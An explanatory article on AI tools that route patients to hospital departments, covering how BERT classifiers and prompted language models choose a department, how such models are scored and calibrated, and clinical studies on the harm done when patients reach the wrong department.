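# Automatic routing of patients to hospital departments: the risks of misdirection and how routing models are validated

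## What department routing is and how the models work

Department routing means choosing a hospital department for a patient based on a description of the problem. A receptionist does it when booking a caller with a rash into dermatology, and a nurse does it at the desk in a hospital lobby. Software now does it too in many hospitals, especially in China. The patient types or speaks a few lines into a phone, and the program recommends a department, often with a booking link. *卫生健康行业人工智能应用场景参考指引*, a November 2024 guide to uses of AI in health care from China's National Health Commission, lists the task as "intelligent outpatient triage", which it describes as recommending a department through dialogue before the visit. The commission's reason is that patients know little medicine and find it hard to get advice inside a hospital, so they end up with the wrong doctors.

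The need for such a tool depends on how patients reach specialists. In many Western countries, general practitioners act as gatekeepers, so a doctor has usually assessed patients before a hospital department sees them. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes China's as a direct-access system, in which patients go straight to a large hospital and choose the department themselves.

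The list of departments can be very long. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PIORS*, found 174 departments in the outpatient records of one public hospital, and *Evolution of the “Internet Plus Health Care” Mode Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* describes a system at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai that covers 79. Knowing roughly which part of the body is at fault may not be enough to choose the right one. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A Disease-Prediction Protocol Integrating Triage Priority and BERT-Based Transfer Learning*, studied a neurological hospital where neurology divides into epilepsy, headache, movement disorders and several other subspecialties, and neurosurgery covers 21 wards. Nurses at guidance desks have traditionally directed patients to departments, under heavy pressure. Bao and colleagues cite a rate of nearly one patient a minute.

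### The right department and the right speed

Suppose a man writes, "I'm 58. Tight chest since this morning, worse on the stairs, and I feel sick." Cardiology is a sensible department for these symptoms, but they can mean a heart attack, so he needs an ambulance rather than a clinic appointment. A program can choose the right department without doing acuity triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient must be seen.

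Much of the research literature calls both tasks "triage", which makes the difference easy to miss. *Alleviating the medical strain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines medical triage as recommending a clinical department. Its example of a text that belongs to surgery describes a patient with sudden, severe chest pain and difficulty breathing. That label may be adequate for training a text classifier, but it would be alarming as advice to the patient.

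Some researchers do separate the tasks. *Patient Triage and Guidance in Emergency Departments Using Large Language Models* tests department choice in a separate phase, with 264 patient scenarios across 33 departments. Bao and colleagues built a simulated nurse that can take seven actions, including "priority assistance" and, separately, recommending a department.

### What the program reads

The simplest input to a routing model is a typed complaint. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Chinese Medical Dialogue System*, collected 439,630 patient questions from a public consultation website, sorted under 14 broad departments. The questions average about 58 characters. People aged 10 to 30 asked most of them, so the data are a poor match for cardiology patients, who tend to be older.

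A second source is the record in which a clinician has already turned the patient's story into a chief complaint, such as "exertional chest tightness, six hours, with nausea". Hospitals hold huge numbers of these records, so developers like to train on them. Wang, Gao and colleagues used 299,827 neurosurgical records and reached 88.38% accuracy. But they designed their system for patients to use on their own phones, and they note that patients lack the standard terminology that staff use. A score on record text is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will route patients who describe their symptoms themselves.

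In a chat, the text grows as the patient answers questions. Some tools fall between a form and a chat. *Research on the online service mechanism of internet hospital* describes one that accepts speech or typing and returns a ranked list of suspected diseases with confidence levels. Patients can then add details, such as the affected part of the body, to refine the recommendation.

### A trained classifier

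Whatever the input, Liu and colleagues write the basic task as a function,

f: H → D

where H is the set of possible texts and D is the hospital's list of departments. D varies a good deal from one Chinese hospital to the next, and this makes it hard to move a model between them. For a worked example, take a small hospital where D has four members: cardiology, gastroenterology, respiratory medicine and paediatrics.

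One way to build f is to train a classifier on top of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The program cuts the complaint into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker in front of them. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers. The network's layers then adjust every vector in the light of the others, so that "tight" beside "chest" comes out differently from "tight" beside "shoes". After the last layer, the marker's vector serves as a summary of the whole text. A final step converts the summary into one score z for each department, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

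p(d) = exp(z_d) / Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose the man's complaint scores 2.0 for cardiology, 1.3 each for gastroenterology and respiratory medicine, and −5 for paediatrics. The probabilities are then about 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and almost zero, so f returns cardiology.

To make the scores useful, developers train the network on texts with a reference label, the department that counts as correct. They adjust the network to reduce the loss, −ln p(correct department). If cardiology is correct, giving it a probability of 0.50 gives a loss of 0.69, while 0.90 gives a loss of 0.11. Wang, Li and colleagues first trained BERT on medical text with 15% of the words hidden, so that it learned to fill in medical vocabulary and colloquial phrases. They then trained on 373,686 of their questions and kept 65,944 for testing.

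Departments with few examples remain a problem. For these, Wang, Li and colleagues add a sentence with a gap to the patient's text and let the model fill the gap with a label. Xiao and colleagues base their whole method on this technique because it works with few labelled cases. An ordinary classifier's list of departments is also fixed at training, so a hospital that opens a new clinic has to retrain it.

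### A prompted language model

A large language model can route patients without being trained on the hospital's own records. The developer writes an instruction, or prompt, and the program inserts the patient's words. The prompt in *ClinicalMC* (2026), a set of tests for clinical decision-making, contains the patient's information, a list of departments, and an instruction to select the most appropriate department and output only its name. With the man's complaint and the four departments filled in, the model generates the answer "Cardiology" token by token.

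Adding a clinic now means editing a list, but the developer has less control over the output. A language model can name a department that the hospital does not have, or change its answer when someone rewords the prompt. It also gives no probability with the department name unless the developer extracts one from the model or asks for it. An instruction to return only a department name rules out answers such as "call an ambulance". This does no harm in a benchmark, but a hospital that used such a prompt with patients would need a separate safeguard, such as a red-flag rule that sends patients with certain symptoms to urgent care whatever the model suggests.

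### A system that asks before it chooses

Both designs can work from a single message, but a single message often leaves out details needed to choose the right department. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second function, g, which takes the conversation so far and produces the next question. Each turn adds a question and an answer to the opening complaint, h₀, so the text becomes h₀, q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂ and so on, and f takes this longer text as its input.

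To measure what a question contributes, they use entropy, a number for how widely the probabilities are spread over the departments:

H = −Σ p(d) log p(d)

With base-2 logarithms, the man's department probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 give an entropy of 1.5 bits. Suppose the system asks whether the tightness spreads anywhere, and he answers that his left arm aches. If cardiology rises to 0.875 and the other two departments fall to 0.0625 each, the entropy drops to 0.67 bits, a gain of 0.83 bits of information. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, however, a sharp fall in entropy did not reliably come with better accuracy. Entropy over departments also doesn't measure danger. The aching arm makes a heart attack more likely, but the calculation includes only the higher probability of cardiology.

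Developers usually limit how many questions the system can ask. In *CP-Env* (2025), a simulated hospital for testing language models, the guidance assistant has a limit on questions per turn and on the number of rounds, and it must finish with a short note and exactly one department. Bao and colleagues instruct their system to ask more questions when a complaint is too vague to route.

Real reception conversations are scarce, so the training data is often synthetic. *C-PATH* (2025) describes a system trained on dialogues that GPT models wrote from structured diagnostic cases. Bao and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn 2,400 hospital records into dialogues with simulated patients of varied age, education and personality. The variety helps, but the dialogues are still a language model's imitation of how patients talk.

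### How to score a model

Suppose the four-department hospital tests a model on 100 patients. In this invented table, the rows show the patients' reference labels and the columns show the department the model suggested first.

| Reference label | Cardiology | Gastroenterology | Respiratory | Paediatrics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 34 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Gastroenterology | 2 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
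| Respiratory | 3 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 20 |
| Paediatrics | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total sent | 39 | 35 | 21 | 5 | 100 |

Top-1 accuracy is how often the first suggestion is correct. The diagonal adds up to 34 + 27 + 16 + 5 = 82, so top-1 accuracy is 82%.

Top-3 accuracy is how often the correct department is among the model's first three suggestions. It cannot be calculated from the table, which records only first choices. If the correct department came second or third for 15 of the 18 patients whom the model got wrong, top-3 accuracy would be 97%. With only four departments, however, picking three at random would include the correct one 75% of the time. With 45 departments, it would do so less than 7% of the time, so a top-3 figure means little without the number of departments.

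A department's recall is the share of patients belonging there that the model routes correctly. It is 34/40, or 85%, for cardiology and 5/10, or 50%, for paediatrics. Precision is the share of patients sent to a department who belong there. It is 34/39, or 87%, for cardiology and 5/5, or 100%, for paediatrics, because the model sends no adults to the children's clinic even though it misses half the children.

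The F1 score combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Here it is 0.86 for cardiology, 0.83 for gastroenterology, 0.78 for respiratory medicine and 0.67 for paediatrics. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these, 0.78. It gives paediatrics, with ten patients, as much weight as cardiology, with forty, so Liu and colleagues report it alongside top-1 accuracy when departments differ in size.

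A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. Suppose a model assigned a probability of 0.9 to its first suggestion for 60 patients and was right for 54 of them, and assigned 0.7 for another 40 and was right for 28. It is well calibrated, since 54/60 is 0.9 and 28/40 is 0.7. A second model that made the same suggestions but assigned 0.95 to each would be poorly calibrated, since only 82 of the 100 were right.

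The difference matters when a hospital wants the model to abstain, which means passing a case to a person instead of choosing a department. Under the first model, a rule that hands over every case below 0.8 would send 40 patients to a nurse, including 12 of the 18 it misrouted. The same rule would send no patients to a nurse under the second model.

### Where the tools are in use

China has adopted department routing fastest. Huang (2026) reports in *AI医生”岛城“上岗”记* that several hospitals in Qingdao have launched AI assistants since 2025, and that patients can describe their symptoms to get a recommended department and specialist. Li and Le wrote in April 2025 about a tool that has been online at Sir Run Run Shaw Hospital in Hangzhou since 2023. The hospital reports an accuracy of 98.7%. Hospitals can also buy routing tools. Tencent Cloud's *Product Introduction*, updated in March 2026, describes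 one that matches complaints to departments or doctors for online registration.

The Children's Hospital of Fudan University in Shanghai has one of the better-documented tools. Gao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Construction and practice of an artificial intelligence-based precision interaction mode*, describe how it began in 2022 as a searchable store of symptoms and matching rules. In March 2025 the hospital added DeepSeek, an open-source Chinese language model. Patients and parents had used the tool 190,800 times by April 2025, but its users made up only about 3% of patients in each of the two years to June 2024.

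DeepSeek spread through China's leading hospitals within weeks of its release in January 2025. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched the public announcements of the country's top 100 hospitals up to June 2025 and found 58 deployments in 48 of them. Twenty-eight were meant to help coordinate appointments, a wider category than department routing. Only 21 of the 58 announcements clearly mentioned an assessment before launch, and none explained the method. Some hospitals may have run unpublished tests. Use will probably grow, since a national plan calls for widespread "smart patient services" by 2027, according to a summary by the Henan government, *Nation aims for AI-fueled healthcare* (2025).

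England is building something that looks similar from the patient's side. In July 2026 NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* set out plans for a triage tool in the NHS App, due to reach all the app's users by April 2028. The tool can direct patients to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, A&E, a community service or advice on self-care. Apart from A&E, the options include no hospital departments, as one would expect where GPs control referral. Because A&E is an option, the tool has to judge urgency routinely, which a program that picks among outpatient clinics doesn't need to do.

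## What happens to patients sent to the wrong department

Most misdirected patients probably waste only a morning. The doctor at the wrong clinic explains the mistake, and the patient books another appointment and waits again. But Xie, Cao and colleagues warn in *The Use of Smartphone-Based Triage to Reduce the Rate of Outpatient Error* (2019) that a wrong booking can also delay treatment while the disease gets worse.

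Nearly all the evidence on delays caused by sending patients to the wrong department concerns mistakes by nurses, doctors or patients. It gives a rough idea of the harm that a routing model would have to reduce. Most of the studies start from patients with a serious disease and look back at where things went wrong, so they can't show how many people went to the wrong department and came to no harm.

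### From the wrong clinic to late treatment

A mistake does little damage if the first doctor spots it and the disease can wait. Harm is more likely when the doctor finds an explanation within their own specialty. This can happen with axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine that rheumatologists treat but that can feel like ordinary back pain. *Patients’ Journey and Burden of Disease Among Patients with Axial Spondyloarthritis* surveyed 150 patients in Greece and found that 53% had first consulted an orthopaedic specialist. Of the 129 who could report their first diagnosis, 63% had received a wrong one, most often sciatica. The median patient reached a rheumatologist a year after the first symptom and started treatment after 19 months. Misdirection probably explains only part of that wait, since some patients may have had pain for months before seeing any doctor. The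 survey also had no comparison group of patients who went straight to a rheumatologist.

Inpatients in the wrong department can move only if another department agrees to take them. A clinician interviewed for *An integrated understanding of the complex drivers of emergency presentations and admissions*, a study of cancer patients, said moving patients out of the wrong specialty was so hard that it could almost be faster to discharge them and send them back to A&E. *Causes of Delayed Transfers From the Emergency Department to Speciality Units* reports that, of 5,922 emergency admissions over six months, 510 waited more than a day for a specialty bed, 166 of them because departments disagreed or refused to take the patient. Those who were eventually moved had spent a median of 51 hours in the emergency department. Not all of them had first been sent to the wrong place, but the figures show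 how long patients can wait when no department accepts them.

A fairer test of misdirection compares patients who have the same disease but started in different departments. Researchers have made this comparison for slipped capital femoral epiphysis, a condition of older children and teenagers in which the top of the thigh bone slips out of position at the hip. In one study covered by the review *Diagnosis of Slipped Capital Femoral Epiphysis*, orthopaedic clinics typically made the diagnosis at the first assessment. Diagnosis typically took four weeks when the child saw a family doctor first and six weeks when the child went to an emergency room. A second study had similar results, but a third found no link between which doctor the child saw first and how long diagnosis was delayed.

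*Delayed diagnosis and misdiagnosis of autoimmune glial fibrillary acidic protein astrocytopathy* makes the same kind of comparison for a rare inflammation of the brain. Eight of the 15 patients diagnosed promptly had gone to neurology first, compared with seven of the 27 diagnosed late. This difference could easily be due to chance. The paper reports a statistically significant P value of 0.039, but its test statistic corresponds to a P value of about 0.08.

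In emergency departments, the first mistake is often in acuity triage, which is the judgment of how urgently a patient needs care. For *Triage Nurses' Perceptions of Patient Safety Errors During Triage*, Fekonja, Fekonja and Gradišnik (2026) interviewed 19 nurses at a Slovenian hospital. The nurses said that triage errors led to longer waits and worse health for the patient, and that an error can also delay someone else who needs immediate treatment. An earlier study that the paper cites found that patients with triage errors stayed longer and needed admission more often, but were no more likely to die. The errors may not have caused the longer stays, since complicated patients are harder to triage and also take longer to treat.

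### Abdominal pain: medicine or surgery

Abdominal pain is one of the hardest complaints to route because so many organs can cause it. *Risk Factors for Emergency Department Unscheduled Return Visits* studied patients who returned unexpectedly to an emergency department. Doctors had made a wrong or late diagnosis in 15.8% of them at the first visit, and abdominal pain roughly tripled the odds of such an error. Six of the returning patients died, five of them after a wrong or late diagnosis.

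The largest study of misdirection itself is *Risk factors for mis-triage between medical and surgical causes in emergency patients* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It used records from January 2024 to December 2025 at Xiangyang Central Hospital in Hubei province, China. The study covered 13,416 adults who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain not caused by injury. It excluded pregnant patients, people who arrived with a diagnosis from another hospital and anyone in cardiac or respiratory arrest.

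A triage nurse had sent each patient to either medicine or surgery. The researchers called it "mis-triage" when that department did not match the final diagnosis. Surgical diseases included appendicitis, bowel obstruction, perforated organs and ruptured aneurysms. Medical diseases included gastroenteritis, pancreatitis and kidney-stone pain that needed no operation.

The nurses had sent 1,076 patients, or 8.02%, to the wrong department. According to the abstract, 58.1% of these errors were surgical patients sent to medicine. But the paper counts 793 surgical patients sent to medicine and 283 medical patients sent to surgery, which makes the share 73.7%. These counts add up to the total, so the higher figure is more believable. By either figure, sending surgical patients to medicine was the more common error, and it can leave a patient with a perforated bowel waiting for a physician who can't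 operate.

The researchers then used logistic regression to separate the effects of several factors. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means errors were more common with that factor, and one below 1 means they were less common. The confidence interval is the range of odds ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Factor | Odds ratio for an error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Walking in, compared with transfer from another hospital | 1.757 | 1.301–2.371 |
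| Each additional symptom | 1.224 | 1.094–1.370 |
| Male patient | 1.140 | 1.005–1.293 |
| Each year of the patient's age | 1.007 | 1.003–1.010 |
| Each point on a 0–10 pain scale | 0.783 | 0.741–0.828 |
| Each year of the nurse's experience | 0.959 | 0.942–0.975 |

The effects of pain score and nurse experience are small per point or per year, but they add up. The odds of misdirection are about 2.7 times as high for a patient who rates the pain at 3 as for one who rates it at 7, and about a third lower when the nurse has ten more years of experience. Fever was less common among the misdirected patients (1.2%) than among the others (2.4%), so its listing as a risk factor in the abstract seems to be a mistake.

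Nurses therefore did worst with patients who had walked in, reported mild pain and seemed fairly well. Zheng and colleagues suggest that severe pain makes a nurse look more carefully. This matters for department routing because people with mild pain are more likely to book a clinic appointment on a phone than to call an ambulance.

The 8.02% is a poor benchmark for software, though. The nurses had only two options and could see the patient and measure blood pressure and temperature, while a routing model may have to choose among dozens of departments from a few typed lines. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 13,416 patients had surgical disease, so readers can't calculate the nurses' recall for surgery. The nurses missed 24% of surgical patients if a quarter of all the patients were surgical, but 12% if half were.

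The researchers also did not measure what happened to the misdirected patients. They cite an earlier study of 1,747 people who called emergency medical services with abdominal pain. Ambulance staff left 12.8% of them at home to look after themselves, and about one in six sought care again within four days. Reviewers judged that leaving them at home was inappropriate for six patients, whose final diagnoses included a ruptured aortic aneurysm and appendicitis with peritonitis. These were cases of under-triage rather than misdirection, but they show that a simple complaint of stomach ache can have a serious cause.

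### Testicular torsion

*A Pair of Testicular Torsion Medicolegal Cases with Caveats* describes a 16-year-old boy who came to an emergency department with nausea, vomiting and pain in the lower right abdomen. The emergency doctor examined his abdomen and ordered blood tests, an ultrasound and a CT scan, all of which looked normal. A surgeon then ruled out appendicitis, and the boy went home. Nobody had examined his genitals. He came back the next day with pain in his right testicle, which surgeons had to remove.

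A boy with testicular torsion may be sent to the wrong department because he can feel the pain in his abdomen. In torsion, the testicle twists on the cord that carries its blood supply, and surgeons need to untwist it within hours. *The diagnosis and treatment of testicular torsion in children* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) explains that nerves from the testicle reach the spinal cord at the same level as nerves from the abdomen, so the pain may begin there. Teenagers may also be too embarrassed to mention their genitals, and small children may be unable to say where it hurts. "Lower right abdominal pain" is a good reason to send someone to general surgery, and a routing model that read only those words would probably do so.

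Mao and colleagues retrospectively studied 73 boys with testicular torsion at a children's hospital in Hefei. Doctors first misdiagnosed 27 of them with conditions such as gastroenteritis, appendicitis or urinary stones. Nearly half of these 27 needed at least two visits. The 27 reached surgery an average of 67 hours after the first symptoms, compared with 37 hours for the boys diagnosed correctly at first, and 67% of them lost the testicle, compared with 41%. But their testicles were more tightly twisted, which itself makes loss more likely. The paper is also unclear about whether all 73 boys or only the 27 first felt symptoms outside the scrotum.

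The chance of saving a testicle falls quickly after testicular torsion begins. *Analysis of factors associated with delayed diagnosis and treatment of testicular torsion* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,005 cases from 48 medical institutions in Chongqing. Surgeons removed the testicle in 5.9% of patients who had surgery within six hours of the first symptoms. The figure was 27.4% between six and 12 hours, 53.0% between 12 and 24 hours and 82.1% after 24 hours. Only 23.8% of patients had surgery within six hours.

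Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Demographic, clinical, and socioeconomic factors associated with delayed diagnosis and management*, found a similar decline but lower rates of removal among 301 boys at a children's hospital in the same city. Surgeons removed the testicle in 2.5% of cases within 12 hours, 24.2% between 12 and 24 hours and 53.5% after that. The rates may be lower partly because these surgeons were less ready to remove a damaged testicle. They left 39 in place even though untwisting had brought no improvement, so the removal rates may understate how many testicles were lost.

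Yi and colleagues also recorded whether the first doctor was a urologist, so their study is the closest there is to a direct test of misdirection in torsion. Of the 306 patients who saw a different kind of doctor first, 65% lost the testicle, compared with 48% of the 699 who saw a urologist first. After adjustment for other factors, patients who saw a non-urologist first had 2.69 times the odds of waiting more than six hours and 1.78 times the odds of losing the testicle.

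These figures may be too low, because the researchers adjusted for misdiagnosis, which is one of the main ways the wrong doctor does harm, and so may have removed part of the effect they were trying to measure. They may also be too high, because a boy with confusing symptoms is both more likely to see a non-urologist and harder to diagnose, whoever sees him. The researchers also had no data on how far patients lived from a hospital or why they came late. The link is probably real, since it makes medical sense and hours of delay clearly matter, but its size is uncertain.

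The type of hospital seems to matter too. In Yu and colleagues' data, the first doctors missed the torsion in 30 of 32 boys who started at a primary-care unit, 32 of 45 who started at a secondary hospital and 20 of 224 who started at a tertiary one. The first two figures are almost certainly too high, because boys diagnosed and treated at a local hospital never reached the children's hospital and so weren't in the study.

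*Are we still too late to preserve the testes?* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 176 studies from 45 countries, with 100,166 cases. The share of patients who sought care within six hours ranged from 14% to 73%. Far fewer studies examined the causes of delay, with 15 on the risk of coming late and 14 on the average time from first symptom to surgery. Misdiagnosis raised the risk of a delay of more than 12 hours by 52% (confidence interval 27% to 83%). For delays of more than 24 hours, the estimated increase was 10%, but the interval ran from a 37% reduction to a 92% increase, which is too wide to be useful.

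Misdiagnosed patients also had longer average times to surgery, but this result rests on two studies with very different findings, one of which is Mao and colleagues' own. The abstract suggests that starting at a smaller hospital significantly raises the risk of delay, but both relevant confidence intervals are consistent with no effect. Sun and colleagues also treated odds ratios as risk ratios, which exaggerates an effect when the outcome is common, as delay is here.

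Surprisingly, they found that patients transferred from another hospital had a 37% lower risk of a delay of more than 24 hours and a shorter average time to surgery. Doctors usually arrange a transfer because they suspect torsion, so the transferred boys are largely those whose first doctor got it right. A boy whom the first doctor sends home with antibiotics doesn't count as a transfer. The result therefore doesn't show that going to the wrong hospital first helps. The five studies behind the result on average times were all American, so it may not apply as well in places where patients find their own way between hospitals.

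### Why mistakes with children cost more

A parent usually describes a small child's symptoms to a routing model, and can report a fever or a swelling but has to guess at the pain. In Yu and colleagues' study, boys under six had about 4.5 times the odds of waiting more than 12 hours for surgery, and the researchers suspect that small children can't judge how serious their discomfort is or express it. *Testicular Torsion in the Undescended Testis of a Four-Year-Old* (Alshaibani and Alshaibani, 2024) describes a boy with delayed development who arrived with a fever and a tender swelling in the groin. The emergency staff did not examine his scrotum at first, and an ultrasound suggested a hernia or a dead lymph node. Only a later examination and more scans showed that a testicle had never descended and had twisted in the groin.

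Symptoms can also move after the parent has described them. Guo and Wu (2023), in *Atypical symptoms of testicular torsion in a 7-year-old child*, report a boy whose pain started in the lower left abdomen and settled in the scrotum about two days later. He was admitted two days after that, with no detectable blood flow in the testicle. A complaint typed into a phone on the first day would not have mentioned the scrotum. Better reading of the text could not have supplied that detail, but a question about the testicles might have prompted somebody to check them.

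The early signs of other childhood emergencies are just as easy to misread, and they vary with age. A baby with meningitis may have a fever and feed badly without the stiff neck that an older patient would mention. Diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood, can begin with vomiting and stomach pain, which a parent may reasonably mistake for a stomach bug. Children with either condition can become critically ill within hours, so a booking for the next morning could be disastrous even if paediatrics is the right department.

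### Adult emergencies that look like ordinary complaints

Adults can usually say where it hurts, but in emergency-adjacent specialties that may not be enough to identify the right department. A patient who says "the room has been spinning since breakfast" usually belongs in an ear, nose and throat clinic, but some patients with dizziness are having a stroke. According to *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke presenting with acute dizziness*, strokes account for 3.2% to 5.5% of emergency visits for acute dizziness. Patients with these strokes often lack the drooping face or weak arm that people associate with a stroke.

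*Hyperacute assessment of vertigo in suspected stroke* cites a review in which emergency departments initially missed 40% of strokes whose only symptom was dizziness or vertigo, compared with 17% of all strokes. Mistaking such a stroke for an inner-ear problem can delay the drugs or procedures that clear the blocked artery (*Dizziness in the emergency department and risk of stroke*). The choice of doctor probably matters, since Kaski (2025), in *Acute vertigo*, attributes many missed cases to non-specialists not knowing the right bedside tests. An MRI can't replace these tests because it can look normal for the first 48 hours.

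A patient having a heart attack could plausibly book gastroenterology or an ear clinic, because the symptoms can appear outside the chest. *Atypical Presentations of Myocardial Infarction* gathered reports of 56 patients, of whom 12 had stomach or bowel discomfort, six had throat pain, five had earache and four had hiccups. Doctors write up cases because they are unusual, so these numbers don't show how often a heart attack starts with earache.

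Two studies of patients with a fully blocked heart artery give a better idea of the consequences. In *Influence of Organisational-Level Factors on Delayed Door-to-Balloon Time*, nurses had put 45.1% of the patients into the three less urgent of five triage levels, though all but six of those 192 patients were in the middle level. In *Pre-Hospital Factors Influencing Time of Arrival at Emergency Departments*, 16.2% of the patients, all in Malaysia, went to a general practitioner first, and they reached an emergency department later than the others. Most general practice clinics in Malaysia lack suitable equipment to record the heart's electrical activity, so a doctor there can easily mistake a heart attack for something harmless. Patients with atypical symptoms had 2.64 times the odds of arriving late.

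Aortic dissection is rarer and even easier to mistake for something else. The inner wall of the body's main artery tears, and the symptoms depend on which branches lose their blood supply. *Delayed Diagnosis of Aortic Dissection* reports that doctors get the first diagnosis wrong in 15% to 39% of cases. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Related factors affecting misdiagnosis of aortic dissection*, found a rate of 39.3% among 219 patients at a hospital in Jiangxi province. The mistaken diagnoses included heart disease, lung infection and stroke. The study excluded patients in whom another hospital already suspected a dissection, so its sample was skewed towards harder cases. *Time critical diagnoses and transfers of patients*, a UK audit of 334 patients, found that misdiagnosis delayed surgery for 15.6% of them.

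Writers on aortic dissection often repeat that 1% to 2% of untreated patients die every hour. *The Aorta Is One Organ; Our Response Is Not* calls this a historical rule of thumb. A 2022 update from an international registry puts the rate at 0.5% an hour over the first 48 hours for patients who do not have surgery and whose tear involves the part of the aorta nearest the heart. At that rate, a patient who spent 12 hours in the wrong department would have about a 6% risk of death, compared with 11% to 22% at the older rates.

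The wrong department can also give a treatment that makes the patient's condition worse. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical features of type A aortic dissection initially presenting with neurological symptoms*, describe 23 patients in Harbin whose dissection looked like a stroke. Only five had chest or back pain, and the hospital admitted all 23 to neurology. Doctors there gave nine of them clot-dissolving drugs, which are standard for stroke but dangerous for a torn aorta, and eight of the nine died. Of the other 14, seven died according to the paper's table, but ten according to its text.

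With so few patients, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers saw no bleeding complications from the drugs, and a dissection that starves the brain of blood is often fatal anyway. Still, the case series shows a problem with using the hospital's own decision as the reference label when testing a routing model. Sudden weakness on one side of the body is a textbook reason to choose neurology, and a model that made the same choice as the hospital for these 23 patients would score 100%.

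Ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo implants outside the womb, poses a similar problem. It can cause lower abdominal pain before a woman knows she is pregnant, so she may well ask for gastroenterology. If the pregnancy ruptures, she can bleed to death. Zheng and colleagues excluded pregnant patients, so their figures don't measure this risk.

### How little is known about software

Routing software did not choose the department in any of these studies. The studies show that misdirection by people can do serious harm. Misdirection by a program probably does some harm too, but there is very little direct evidence. Xie and colleagues studied a program that patients used to book clinics, and measured wrong bookings and patient satisfaction. They did not measure late diagnoses, complications or deaths, so their results can't show whether the program made patients safer.

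Harm from routing software would be hard to trace. Suppose a program sends a boy with testicular torsion to gastroenterology, and his parents later take him to another hospital. The surgeon there will record how late he arrived but may never hear about the program. Staff at the first hospital may know only that he missed a follow-up appointment. Even a good incident-reporting system would overlook the case unless somebody connected the two visits.

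It's unclear whether software would make more of these mistakes than people do. The nurses whom Fekonja and colleagues interviewed blamed many errors on tiredness, interruptions and crowds, which don't affect a program. But a program that reads only text can't detect that a patient is pale or doubled over. Its mistakes may also be more uniform. Some nurses may forget to ask a teenage boy with a stomach ache about his testicles, but a program that treats the ache as a bowel problem will probably do so for every boy who types the same words.

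## Why overall accuracy can hide dangerous errors

Overall accuracy gives every error the same weight. Sending a patient with eczema to the allergy clinic lowers a model's score as much as giving a boy with testicular torsion a gastroenterology appointment the following week instead of sending him to emergency care. Emergencies are also rare among people who book clinic appointments. If 2% of these patients need emergency care, a model that never recommends it can still be 98% accurate.

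Averages can mislead even where urgent cases are common. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a language-model tool for acuity triage on 10,030 emergency department cases. The better version under-triaged 13.1% of all patients, but 67.1% of those who belonged in the most urgent of five levels. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a patient at the top level can only be placed too low. Nearly all the under-triaged patients in that group were placed just one level too low. More worryingly, the other version put 45.1% of the most urgent patients at the third level or lower.

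*Collaborative Medical Triage under Uncertainty* (2025) goes beyond accuracy by sorting department-routing errors into two kinds. Its system chose the right main department but the wrong subspecialty in 15.4% of cases, which the paper calls low-risk, and the wrong main department in 10.4%. This split is useful but crude. Booking a stroke patient into a headache clinic would presumably count as a low-risk error, because both conditions belong to neurology.

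### Putting a cost on each error

A cost matrix gives each kind of error its own weight. In the invented example below, booking a non-emergency patient into the wrong clinic, which wastes roughly a morning, has a weight of 1. A false emergency, meaning a patient sent to emergency care who could have gone to a clinic, has a weight of 2. A missed emergency has a weight of 100, whichever clinic the patient goes to instead.

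| Patient needs | Sent to cardiology | Sent to gastroenterology | Sent to emergency care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gastroenterology | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Emergency care | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The expected cost of an option a is its average cost over everything the patient might need, weighted by probability:

EC(a) = Σ p(d) × C(a, d)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. The expected cost of option a is the sum of p(d) × C(a, d) over all departments d, where p(d) is the probability that the patient needs d and C(a, d) is the cost of choosing a when the patient needs d.

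Suppose a woman types "stomach ache since last night, can't keep food down", and the model gives probabilities of 0.90 for gastroenterology, 0.06 for cardiology and 0.04 for emergency care. The expected costs are:

- gastroenterology: 0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 100 = 4.06
- cardiology: 0.90 × 1 + 0.04 × 100 = 4.90
- emergency care: 0.96 × 2 = 1.92

The rule sends her to emergency care, although the model gives a very low probability that she needs it. If every error had a cost of 1, the same rule would pick the most probable department. Judging a model by its accuracy therefore amounts to using a cost matrix in which all errors are equally bad.

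Elkan shows that multiplying every cost by the same number changes no decisions, so a hospital only needs to decide how the costs compare. He also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For instance, a heart attack does some damage even with prompt treatment, so the cost of missing one should include only the extra harm from the delay.

### The threshold for urgent referral

The choice between emergency care and an ordinary clinic comes down to a single threshold. Let p be the probability that the patient needs emergency care, and assume for simplicity that the program would pick the right clinic for everyone else. Booking a clinic then has an expected cost of p × C(miss), and sending the patient to emergency care has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Emergency care is the better choice when

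p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

Adding p × C(false alarm) to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

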